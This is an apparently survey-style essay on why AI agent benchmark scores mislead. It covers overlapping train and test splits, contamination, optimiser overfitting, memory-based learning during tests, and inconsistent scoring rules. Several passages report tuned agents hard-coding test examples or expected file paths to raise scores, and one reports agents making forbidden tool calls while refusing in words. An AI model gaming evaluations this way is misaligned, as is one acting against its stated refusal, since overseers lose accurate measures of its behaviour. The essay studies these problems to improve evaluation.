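The held-out types also differ in how closely they resemble the training types. Liu and colleagues kept heating in their training data, and cooling a tomato takes nearly the same steps as heating one, with a fridge in place of a microwave. By contrast, none of Ye and colleagues' training types involves switching on a lamp.

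Park and Kwon's scores seem to come from another set of games. Their agent's out-of-distribution scores on ALFWorld, such as 49.29% and 50.71%, match whole numbers of successes out of 140 but not out of 134. One competing agent's scores match whole numbers of successes out of 78. Out-of-distribution scores from these papers can't be compared directly with each other, even though they all describe generalisation on ALFWorld.

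### New tasks may also be harder tasks

Agents usually score lower on out-of-distribution tasks, and papers tend to treat the drop as a measure of how badly an agent generalises. Part of it may come from the tasks themselves. Park and Kwon's results on ScienceWorld, with the model Llama-3.1 8B, allow a rough check because they include ReAct, a method that gives the model a few examples in its prompt but no training:

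| Agent | In-distribution score | Out-of-distribution score | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no training | 23.2 | 10.3 | 56% |
| Glider, trained | 60.5 | 34.4 | 43% |
| *Multi²*, trained | 67.6 | 30.7 | 55% |

The untrained agent, ReAct, lost as large a share of its score on the out-of-distribution tasks as *Multi²* did. ReAct had not practised the in-distribution tasks either, so lack of practice can hardly explain its drop. The out-of-distribution tasks also took more steps on average. Much of the drop for *Multi²* may therefore be due to the tasks being harder rather than unfamiliar, although the comparison is rough because ReAct had few points to lose.

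With one of the three models, the ranking changed as well. *Multi²* led Glider by 7 points on familiar templates but trailed it by nearly 4 on new ones. With the other two models, it led on both. Researchers who report an out-of-distribution score should also report an untrained agent's score on both sets, just as they should include an unselected agent when they test on a fresh seed window.

### How training tasks get into the test

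The two sides of a split can share most of their content even when no episode ID appears in both. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, document an extreme case in their own data. They released 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, for training programs that detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. They shuffled the records and put 70% in the training set, 15% in validation and 15% in test.

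Each record is set in a "world" made up of a user, a company and some contacts. Every task template and almost every world appeared in all three sets, and 1,868 of the 1,881 test records shared a world with the training set. Because of how the records were generated, most worlds in four of the five subject areas belonged to a single category, such as successful attacks or harmless work.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain then wrote a program that ignores what the agent does. It looks up the test record's world in the training set and predicts the most common category there. It correctly distinguished attacks from other records 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no attack". A detector that scores 86% on this split may therefore have learned only people's names. In email, where every world occurred in every category, the program was right only 47.7% of the time.

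A search for exact duplicates isn't enough. In these data, 99.7% of the messages that contained an attack were unique, yet a quarter of them shared a four-word phrase. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders, or dividing the data by world so that no test world appears in training.

Official splits can have similar problems. Park and Kwon found that ScienceWorld tasks with different split labels can share templates or even instances, so they divided the tasks by whether each task specification occurred in their training data. This gives a cleaner test of their agent, but a team with different training data would need a different split. Verma and colleagues likewise amended Mind2Web's cross-task set because it overlapped with the training set.

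An agent can also carry over what it learns from one test task to another. AppWorld keeps a scenario's three tasks together, so no test task has a close relative in training, but each has two in the test set. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that saves the functions it writes and reuses them. In their default evaluation, the agent could reuse functions from other tasks in the same scenario, which were identified by the test set's own labels. By the third task of a scenario, it may therefore have practised on two very similar ones. It completed 72.0% of the tasks in the normal test set, against 69.2% for a comparable agent without saved functions. The researchers describe this setup as an idealised case and also tried ways of finding useful functions without the labels.

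### A test that readers can run

Anyone who has the training and test tasks can check, with a small program and some reading, whether a split holds out what it is supposed to.

1. List the properties of every task: its template, objects, room or website, user, applications, task type and domain.
2. For each property, calculate the share of test tasks whose value also occurs in training. For the property that the paper claims to hold out, the share must be zero. The others show what the agent could already know. For worlds in *AgentDrift*, the share is 99.3%.
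3. Replace names, dates and amounts in the instructions with placeholders, and find the most similar training instruction for each test instruction.
4. Read the most similar pairs, and decide whether they are really different tasks.
5. Try to solve the test without a model. Replay the recorded solution of the most similar training task, or predict the answer from a shared property as Pinjari and Saint-Germain did.

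A simple measure for step 3 is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Put a hot mug in cabinet" and "put a hot cup in cabinet" share five of seven words, so their similarity is 0.71. "Place a heated mug inside the cupboard" shares only two of eleven words with the first instruction, a similarity of 0.18, although it describes the same task. A low value therefore doesn't prove that two tasks are different. Comparing the actions in their solutions can catch some pairs that word counts miss.

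Step 5 is the most convincing because it measures whether the overlap helps. Two tasks may share a template and still need very different solutions. But if replaying an old solution completes 40% of the test tasks, a score of 45% is poor evidence that an agent can handle anything new. If replay completes none, the overlap may still help an agent in ways other than simple copying.

### Is a public test set still unseen?

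All of these splits restrict what an agent's builders use for training, but not what the language model's developer used. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, which may include material from a public benchmark. This is called contamination. The training data may contain the test instructions, published logs of successful attempts, or the environment's source code. For software repair tasks taken from public projects, it may contain the accepted fix.

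ALFWorld's games have long been public, and current models solve them easily. Ye and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max on the 134 games without giving it any training or memory from ALFWorld. It solved 129, including all 35 games of the types that their other agents had not practised. The model may be good at household tasks in general, it may have read about ALFWorld, or both, and we can't tell which from the score. The division into seen and unseen types had no meaning for this model, because its makers may already have supplied whatever the researchers withheld.

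Dates can help separate the explanations. Suppose a model completes 60% of the repairs published before its training data ends and 48% of those published later. The later repairs may simply be harder. If an older model, whose training data ends before both groups, scores 41% and 38%, then 3 of the 12 points could be due to difficulty and the other 9 to contamination. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true.

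Another check is to change task details that shouldn't matter, such as names, wording and layout, and see whether the score falls. A fall may mean that the model saw the original tasks in training, but it can also mean that the agent handles unfamiliar wording poorly. Researchers can also ask the model to complete a test instruction from its first few words. Success is strong evidence that the instruction was in the training data, but failure proves little, since a model can benefit from text that it can't reproduce.

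Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that overfitting by agent builders is a much more serious problem than contamination, because builders can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent. If a benchmark has only a few hundred public tasks, an agent could in principle score 100% by looking up the solutions in a table.

### New tasks, secret tasks and generated tasks

Time-based test sets use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, both introduced in 2025, collect new software repair tasks from GitHub. SWE-rebench flags results from models released after a task was created, since those models could have trained on it.

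Such a set loses its protection as newer models come out, so its maintainers have to keep adding tasks. Scores from different months then refer to different tasks, so researchers must run two agents on the same dated window to compare them. A short window may hold few tasks, which makes scores less precise. With 50 repairs and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. An agent with web access may also find the real fix online, however recent the task is.

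Only the people who run the test can see the tasks in a private test set. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has a public set from 11 code repositories, a hidden set from 12 others, and a third set from 18 private repositories that belong to start-ups. Because the repositories differ between sets, a lower score on the hidden tasks could reflect harder code as well as contamination of the public set.

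Testers can't keep tasks fully secret from a model that runs on its owner's computers, because they have to send it the tasks. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, therefore has two hidden sets. The "semi-private" set is for testing companies' hosted models. The fully private set is only for contest entries that run without internet access, so it is still usable if the semi-private puzzles leak.

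Generated tasks are a third option. Li and colleagues' system can produce new versions of its shop whenever the old ones become familiar. Like fresh seeds, new versions make memorised solutions less useful but leave the generator's templates unchanged. A generator can also produce many faulty tasks, so the system tests each new version and checks that the change works as intended before creating tasks for it.

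| Remedy | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based tasks | The model can't have trained on them | Difficulty changes, protection expires, answers may be online |
| Private tasks | Builders can't tune to individual tasks | Outsiders can't check them, and hosted models receive them |
| Generated tasks | Memorised solutions are of little use | Templates repeat, and faults in the generator affect many tasks |

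### Secrecy against outside checks

Test tasks are worth keeping secret because agent builders can overfit to published ones, even without bad intentions, as STeP shows, and nobody can inspect every agent for shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore make benchmark developers responsible for preventing such shortcuts and advise them to consider keeping test sets secret. Secrecy matters most for public leaderboards, where many teams have a reason to raise their scores on the same tasks for years.

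The argument for making test tasks public is that outsiders can find mistakes. If ALFWorld's games were private, readers couldn't recount them and discover that papers disagree about them. Kapoor and colleagues needed the tasks and the agents' code to find that the evaluations of STeP and another agent had marked some failed tasks as successes. With a private set, the organisers may be the only people who can notice an impossible task or a faulty success test. Other researchers also can't run a new agent on it without the organisers' help, or pair results task by task.

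Organisers can reduce this drawback. Before testing begins, they can publish a checksum of the secret tasks to make later changes detectable. They can let a few outside researchers inspect the set, publish each agent's results under anonymous task IDs, and release the tasks after retiring them. They can also run a freely available agent on the public and private sets to measure how much harder the private tasks are.

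A public task set is usually better for a paper that compares two agents, because others can repeat the comparison and look for leaks. A claim about new websites or new types of task also requires testing on unused websites or task types, which the paper can publish with the results.

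## Agents that are tuned on or learn from the benchmark

Many agents now change without anyone editing them by hand. An optimiser, usually another language model, reads records of failed episodes, rewrites the agent's prompt or harness code, runs the new version and keeps it if the score goes up. Other agents change as they work, by saving notes or reusable procedures, often called skills, after each task and looking them up during later ones.

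Agents that are tuned on or learn from the benchmark need stricter protocols than agents that stay the same. An automatic search can exploit a fixed set of tasks in hours. For example, 200 ten-minute attempts, run ten at a time, take three hours and twenty minutes. An agent that saves notes during a test can use what it learned from one episode in the next, so the episodes are no longer independent trials.

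### What an automatic search picks up

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared three optimisers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Each optimiser started from the same agent and had 200 attempts to improve it on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones, with two attempts at each task. Each optimiser then got another 200 attempts to improve its agent on all 22.

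GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites only the prompt, raised the score on the first 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks, the agent with the rewritten prompt scored 54.5%, while the unmodified agent scored 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons that named three of the 12 tasks. The lesson for the web server setup task gave the file path that the test would probably check.

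The percentages hide how few attempts are involved. The paper gives the score on the new tasks alone only for RELAI-VCL, the optimiser that its authors built, but subtraction gives the others:

| Optimiser | First 12 tasks, 24 attempts | 10 new tasks, 20 attempts | All 22 after more tuning, 44 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
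| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

Across all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent had 24 successes, one fewer than the unmodified agent. The task-specific lessons in the GEPA agent's prompt are better evidence of overfitting than the scores. The paper ranks RELAI-VCL first for transfer, but that ranking includes the 12 tasks used for tuning. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness did at least as well as RELAI-VCL. Meta Harness had changed the harness code in general ways, such as making it recognise more reliably when a command had finished.

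*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a much wider gap. The researchers had coding agents build other agents. In ten of the 25 assignments, the builder started from scratch with a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit versions and see their scores on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the builder had never seen.

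Eleven of these 50 runs ended with an agent that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One had the two examples hard-coded. But overfitting doesn't account for the whole gap, because the unseen cases were designed to test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. A builder that neglected those parts would score badly even if it hadn't adapted anything to the examples.

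The five assignments to improve an existing agent give a cleaner comparison, because the visible and unseen tasks came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of this difference is selection bias, since the researchers froze the version with the best visible score. But some builders had also written rules for the visible tasks. On one benchmark, two builders used rules that matched keywords in a request to ready-made instructions. Their agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible tasks, but each lost about 15 points on the unseen ones.

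### A protocol for agents that change

Researchers can prevent most of these problems with a few rules, which they should fix before the search begins.

1. **Use three separate streams of tasks.** These are the usual development, validation and test data: a learning stream, an acceptance stream for deciding which changes to keep, and the final test.
2. **Limit the feedback from each stream.** Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, show the optimiser every result and log from the learning tasks, but only an average score from the acceptance tasks. It gets nothing from the test.
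3. **Give every method the same start, task order and budget.** The budget should cover all attempts, including those spent on rejected versions.
4. **Keep the old version unless a new one beats it on the acceptance stream.** In the two-phase study, every version from Meta Harness's second round did worse than the agent it started from. The final score still belongs to one of those versions, with 26 successes instead of 30.
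5. **Freeze the agent before the test,** including its memory and skills.
6. **Let the agent read its memory during the test but not write to it.** *EvoDisco* follows this rule: the agent can still retrieve memories, but it can't add any or reorganise them. The agent also shouldn't learn whether it passed.
7. **Score the starting agent on the same test,** as with a fresh seed window.

Enforcing these rules in software is safer than putting them in the optimiser's instructions. Ursekar and colleagues keep the test tasks off the machine where the optimiser works, and a separate server runs the test after the optimiser has named its final version. A simple check for memory is to compare its checksums from before and after the test, since a difference means something wrote to it in between.

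Optimisers' budgets are hard to equalise. HarnessOpt-Bench limits how often an optimiser can run the agent it is improving, but not how long the optimiser can reason. An optimiser that reasons for longer may therefore win while using much more compute. A paper should state which resources it matched and report the use of the others.

### Learning during the test

An agent should not be frozen during testing if the claim is that it improves on the job. In *EvoWeave* (2026), the agent starts with an empty memory and works through the test tasks in order, and it can use what it saves after one task in the next. It attempts each task once and never sees the benchmark's evaluation of its attempts. All the methods compared follow these rules and take the tasks in the same order.

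The resulting score depends on the whole stream, because an agent can use what it learns from one task on later ones. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks of a new kind, and 70% once it has seen one like it. In a stream with three tasks of each kind, it will average (40 + 70 + 70) / 3, or 60%. In a stream with one task of each kind, it will average 40%. Both figures are correct, but neither should be compared with a frozen agent's score.

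Task order also matters. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents with memory on WebArena in the default numerical order and in two shuffled orders. Shuffling lowered their scores considerably, often below those of the same agents without memory. The paper suggests that the default order had acted as an unintended curriculum. Using the benchmark's own order for every method, as *EvoWeave* does, is fair to the methods but doesn't show whether the result would hold in another order.

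Freezing the memory before the test doesn't remove this effect, because the order of the learning tasks determines what is in the memory. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) kept the learning tasks, test tasks, settings and seeds the same and changed only the order of five learning tasks. It tried three orders, and a different method came first each time:

| Order of the five learning tasks | Best method |
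|---|---|
| Original | SkillOpt |
| Reversed | SkillBoost |
| Another fixed order | Consolidated Memory |

In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), shuffling the learning tasks also changed how well an agent with a frozen memory solved programming problems. Adding a filter that could reject new memories raised the scores and made them vary less. The order of learning tasks acts much like a training seed, so researchers should run several orders, use the same ones for every method, and report the spread as well as the average.

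### Repairing old failures and solving new tasks

An agent that has studied its failures may do better on the tasks it failed without doing better on others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured these two kinds of improvement separately. For each model, they collected tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent then worked through these tasks, starting with an empty memory, skill file or harness record and updating it only after failures. It never received the correct answers or any scores.

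After each update, the researchers let the agent retry the task it had just failed. At intervals they also froze a copy of the agent and ran it on a separate set of tasks. Across three learning methods, ten models and four benchmarks, the agents solved some failed tasks on the retry, but their scores on the separate set rarely improved for long and sometimes fell. Extending the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks didn't change this.

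The retries probably overstate the repairs, because some retries would have succeeded anyway. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row 41% of the time, and will still have a 20% chance on the fifth attempt. Retrying without the new memory would show how much of the recovery is luck.

Many of the lessons were wrong. When the researchers inspected the notes that one mid-sized model had made on ALFWorld, 46.5% of the updates gave the wrong cause for the failure. Other notes left out an important condition, for example by turning advice to go back before a new search into a rule to always go back. Even correct lessons helped little on new tasks. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified, the final score on the separate set was no better than without lessons in four of five set-ups.

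Agents that learned from successes improved more on new tasks than those that learned from failures. Only a successful episode contains a complete working procedure. However, the successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had never solved, so the two groups of agents also practised on different tasks.

### Ruling out other causes

Even a real improvement on a later task may have nothing to do with what the agent remembers. In Minecraft, for instance, an agent might do better because it still has an axe from the previous task. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore resets the world and the agent's possessions after a source task, where the agent gains experience, and carries over only its saved memory to a target task, where it is scored.

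They compared four conditions with the same five seeds: no experience, experience with a related task, experience with an unrelated task, and related experience in a shuffled order. The table gives the average share of stages completed in the target task.

| Target task | None | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another type of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Making a wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
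| Making a stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience never beat no experience on this measure. For the wood task, related experience scored 5 points above the average of the unrelated and shuffled conditions, but the 95% interval runs from −72 to +82 points. That lead comes from a single seed, and without it related experience would trail by 19 points. The agents also often failed at the earliest steps, such as collecting wood, so they had little chance to use anything they had learned about tools. The study found no sign that experience helped, but it is much too small to rule out a benefit.

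*PAST-Bench* (2026) applies similar controls to personal assistants. It scores each later episode with and without access to what the assistant saved earlier. Control episodes measure how much the score could rise through shortcuts, such as familiar wording or an outdated memory. The benchmark counts a gain as learning only if it exceeds that amount.

### Does the search beat simply trying again?

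An optimiser that runs each task five times gets five chances to solve it, so a fair comparison gives the original agent five chances too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaging over three models. In one experiment, the methods had to settle on a final answer without seeing any test results. In another, they could see whether each attempt had passed.

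| Method | No test results: final answer correct | With test results: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Original harness, each attempt building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness revised for all tasks together | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised for each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |

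In both experiments, revising the harness for all tasks together did worse than trying again. A paper that compared the revised harness's 79.0% only with the 67.6% for a single attempt would report a gain of 11 points, although five attempts without revision gain 14.

The researchers also divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for learning, 10 for acceptance and 34 for the test. The average score on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. They attribute this to severe overfitting, but even on the tasks used for the search, the revised harness was only 2.1 points better in a single attempt. With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, the standard error of the change could easily be 3 or 4 points, so the result rules out a large general improvement but not one of a few points.

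### Differences too small to count

HarnessOpt-Bench reports the share of the possible improvement that an optimiser achieves:

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On a set of questions about office documents, the starting agent scored 0.341. The best combination of model and coding harness achieved g = 0.63, which means a final score of about 0.76. Ursekar and colleagues give each of their four benchmarks a resolution band, from ±0.035 to ±0.066, and treat smaller differences as unresolved. They calculated each band by scoring the same agent twice on the same tasks, taking the median difference, and adjusting it for the three attempts per task in the final test.

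This is a useful but lenient minimum. If the band is simply the median difference between identical agents, after adjustment, two equally good agents would appear different about half the time, because half of all such differences are larger than the median. For normally distributed noise, a band that identical agents exceed only 5% of the time would be about 2.9 times as wide, or ±0.13 instead of ±0.045 for the office questions. The paper warns that the band is not a significance test.

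The band also covers only the noise in scoring a finished agent, not the variation between searches, which can be large. The model Kimi K3 worked on the office questions twice with the same coding harness and scored 0.23 and 0.59. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol built three versions of the same addition to a tutoring agent, and they scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. To compare two optimisers, researchers therefore need to repeat the entire search several times, rather than only test one finished agent more thoroughly.

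### More reliable or more capable

A tuned harness can raise the average score without enabling the agent to solve any new tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running each task 64 or 128 times with the original and the tuned harness. On a set of legal questions, pass@1 rose from 19% to 44%, but pass@64 rose only from 53% to 56%. The agent mostly became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer. With the tuned harness, it solved seven questions that it had never solved with the original, but never solved four that it had.

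On the hard questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, pass@1 rose with one harness while pass@128 fell below its original value. That harness came from a search with looser limits on model calls and retrieved passages, and the result isn't typical. In the main experiments, pass@128 on these questions stayed at 71% or rose to 73%. On hard AppWorld tasks, it rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%, so tuning extended what the agent could do there. The extra coverage is useful mainly to a system that can check its answers or learn from its rare successes.

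Kim and colleagues also took a harness tuned on three classification datasets and tested it on three others. Pass@1 rose slightly on two, but pass@64 fell by 6 to 11 points on all three. Reading the code revealed a cause of the drop. The harness chose its instructions based on the number and length of the possible labels. For a set of banking questions, it chose a prompt that allowed several labels, although each question had only one correct label.

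### Tuned harnesses that transfer

Some tuned harnesses also work on tasks that weren't used to tune them. Feng and colleagues used the same procedure as on ALFWorld to tune a harness for VLABench, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. They took learning and acceptance tasks only from its standard track. Compared with the starting harness, success rose by 16 points on a track that requires common sense, 16 on one with more complicated instructions, and 5 on one with unfamiliar textures. The overall gain was 12 points across 680 tasks from these three tracks, which is unlikely to be luck.

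A simplified version of their optimiser, which used only each episode's success or failure, gained 4 points on the standard track and lost 2 on the others. The full version also examined the information the model received before each action and how it responded, which may have led to more general changes. But the test still used the same six basic kinds of task. The researchers chose these partly because of known gaps between the tracks, so the gain might be smaller on a random selection.

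Tuning to a known task is also legitimate when the claim covers only that task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one revised during play on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with the changing one. Since the aim was to master each game within that limit, adapting to the game was part of the task. The result is evidence of how well the system learns a game in 2,000 actions, but not that the final harness would help in another game.

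A company that wants an agent for a single routine job can tune it on last month's cases, freeze it and test it on this month's. Hard-coding the company's forms and file locations would then be good engineering. The score would be a fair estimate of the agent's performance on that job as long as the forms stay the same.

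## From recorded episodes to a reported score

Two researchers can publish different scores from the same recorded episodes, because each has to choose a rule for turning the records into one number. The ten episodes below come from an invented set of school science experiments. The agent earns points for each stage it completes, up to 100 per experiment, and loses them if it ruins the experiment.

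| Episode | Task | How it ended | Final score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Boil water | Completed | 100 each | 100 each |
| 5 | Boil water | Step limit | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | Boil water | Server crashed at the start | None | None |
| 7 | Grow a plant | Completed | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | Grow a plant | Agent killed the plant | 0 | 75 |
| 9 | Grow a plant | Step limit | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | Grow a plant | Server crashed at the start | None | None |

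Three defensible rules give three different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments completed, with crashes as failures | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Share of experiments completed, without the crashes | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Average highest score, without the crashes | 640 / 8 | 80 out of 100 |

The first rule is suitable for measuring how often the whole system, including the servers, produces a result. The second is suitable for comparing agents, provided that the agents didn't cause the crashes. The third gives credit for progress, which helps to distinguish agents that rarely finish. But the same agent scores 30 points higher under the third rule than under the first.

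### Crashes, timeouts and missing answers

Masters and colleagues examined how 50 popular code repositories for testing or training models handled failed runs, as the code stood in April 2026. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. One repository has two scoring programs that behave differently, so there are 51 entries in total. Of these, 11 include serious failures in the score without disclosing it, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and 9 log them somewhere but not beside the score. The researchers chose the repositories to cover several kinds of software, not at random, so the result isn't an estimate for all agent code. But the list includes the official code of SWE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks.

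Even programs for the same benchmark can handle the same failure differently. Masters and colleagues read the code of four programs to work out what each would do if the software that tests a SWE-bench repair timed out. The official program would count a failure, another might try again and record a success, and the other two would leave the repair out of the submission, reducing the total by one. One timeout among 500 repairs would hardly change the score, but with 50 timeouts, an agent with 225 successes would score 45% if they counted as failures and 50% if they were left out.

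SWE-agent and Agentless both used GPT-4o on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of them, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing repairs counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. The first figure is more useful here because a user who asks for a repair and gets nothing has not been helped. Excluding missing repairs can also reward an agent for avoiding hard tasks.

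A server crash is different if the agent had no part in it, but the cause isn't always clear, since an agent may have crashed the server by filling its memory. Timeouts can be just as hard to interpret. A limit of 50 steps is the same for every agent, but a limit of ten minutes may cut off an agent only because its server is busy.

Rerunning interrupted episodes avoids having to choose between scoring them zero and excluding them, but it could also give an agent a second chance after a real failure. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for spacecraft agents with memory, handles this by clearing unfinished work after an infrastructure failure, resuming the run and keeping a record of every attempt. It also marks some invalid results separately, such as those from requests that went over budget.

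The scoring program may not follow the written rule. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) asks agents to find drug targets in synthetic patient data. One version of the data has no target to find, and an agent that neither names nor rejects any target earns 15 points for restraint. According to the prompt, an episode that runs out of turns "scores nothing", but the program treats a missing submission as an empty one. In one set of runs, six of the eight episodes that earned these 15 points had no submission.

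### Final score or highest score

Papers on ScienceWorld score episodes differently. Ye and colleagues use the score at the last step, while Liu and colleagues, in *Agentic Critical Training*, use the highest score the agent reached at any point. In episode 8 of the invented set, the agent completed most of the task and then killed the plant, so the episode scores 0 under the first rule and 75 under the second.

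Agents on ScienceWorld do lose points they have earned. Ye and colleagues built a training set of 22,962 steps from earlier runs, and 4,882 of those steps came from runs that had scored points but ended at zero. Such runs, which would all have earned credit under the other rule, weren't rare, but these figures don't give their share of all runs because Ye and colleagues selected the steps by score.

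The best trained agent scored 66.9 in Ye and colleagues' paper and 34.6 in Liu and colleagues'. The scoring rule can't explain this gap, because Liu and colleagues used the highest score, which can only help an agent, and also allowed 50 steps instead of 20. The gap must come from the agents or the episodes. Ye and colleagues' 175 episodes cover only 11 types of task, while Liu and colleagues' set covers all 30.

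The final score is closer to what a user would get, while the highest score better shows how far a weak agent got. Liu and colleagues also record how often the agent reaches a score of 100. As long as an episode ends when the agent completes the task, this rate is the same whether the final or highest score is used, so it is useful to report alongside either.

### Different definitions of success

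Masters and colleagues also tested how much the reporting rule matters by applying different rules to saved results, without running any agent again:

| Benchmark | What they varied | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | How the code extracts and runs an answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | How the code extracts an answer | 1.0 point |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing repairs count | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
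| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench | Final database or list of actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning contests | Better than the median entrant or a gold medal | 20.9 points |

The largest change was on MLE-bench, where the same submissions scored 34.2% when they only had to beat the median entrant and 13.3% when they had to win gold. This change is also the least surprising, because winning gold is a stricter requirement. The τ-bench result is more worrying because both graders are supposed to measure whether the agent handled the customer's request, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One grader checks that the database ends up correct, and the other compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. The researchers could only use benchmarks with at least two public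 scoring rules, so these changes may not be typical.

A grader can also miss failures by checking only an agent's text and not its tool calls. Masters and colleagues examined 4,855 responses that a safety benchmark had scored as safe based on their text. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had also made a forbidden tool call, usually while refusing the request in words.

### A 13-point gap between two harnesses

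The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public leaderboard that runs many models through shared software. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, HAL tested nine models with two harnesses. One, Tool-Calling, was written for the benchmark, and the other, Generalist, is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data, Generalist completed 30%, 13 percentage points less than Tool-Calling. A reader might conclude that using a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

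Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to ungraded episodes. The grader runs only when an episode formally ends, which happens when the agent uses a tool such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often ended with a closing message that the simulated customer didn't answer with the stop marker, so the grader never ran and the software stored a zero. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

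Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded the missing episodes by the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose to 43%, which closed the gap. Excluding the ungraded episodes would also have been wrong. If the 51% also holds for these 41 tasks, the Generalist succeeded in about 59% of its graded episodes, far above the 43% it scored across all episodes.

Most of the improvement came from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark counts these as successes if the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing, and much of the improvement is therefore weak evidence of skill. The comparison is still fair because the same rule applies to both harnesses. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's success rate rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the newly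 counted successes.

The tie is also an average over models with very different results. After re-grading, the Generalist was 11 points ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 points behind with o3, and it still trailed with seven of the nine models. Most of those gaps were small and could easily be noise, since there were only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes per model.

Liu found two other faults in HAL's records. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the call inside it, and the cost column added both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, the error could change which agent looked like better value.

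The other fault put the grader's actions into the agents' logs. The grader runs the reference solution in the agent's environment to find out what the database should look like, and the environment records those actions in the same list as the agent's. This happened in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the log showed a complete correct solution. A model trained on these logs would have been trained partly on the reference solutions.

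Liu reported the three faults on 3 September 2026. By 7 October, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they warn that some costs are too high, describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, and tell users to remove the reference actions from the logs. But as of 3 November they had not corrected the scores, costs or logs, and τ-bench's maintainers had not replied to a report about the code that mixes the two sets of actions.

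Liu's audit also needed a correction. The first version checked only the end of each log for the grader's actions and missed 73 Generalist episodes where they appeared in the middle.

### When the grader changes

Benchmark maintainers regularly fix mistakes in their graders, and old results then need re-grading to stay comparable. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command for this. Liu re-graded saved episodes with several versions of the software:

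| Tasks | What changed | Effect | Warning to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code | One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth | Release notes said scores weren't comparable |
| Airline | New success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results changed, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points | Release notes listed the fixes but didn't mention comparability |
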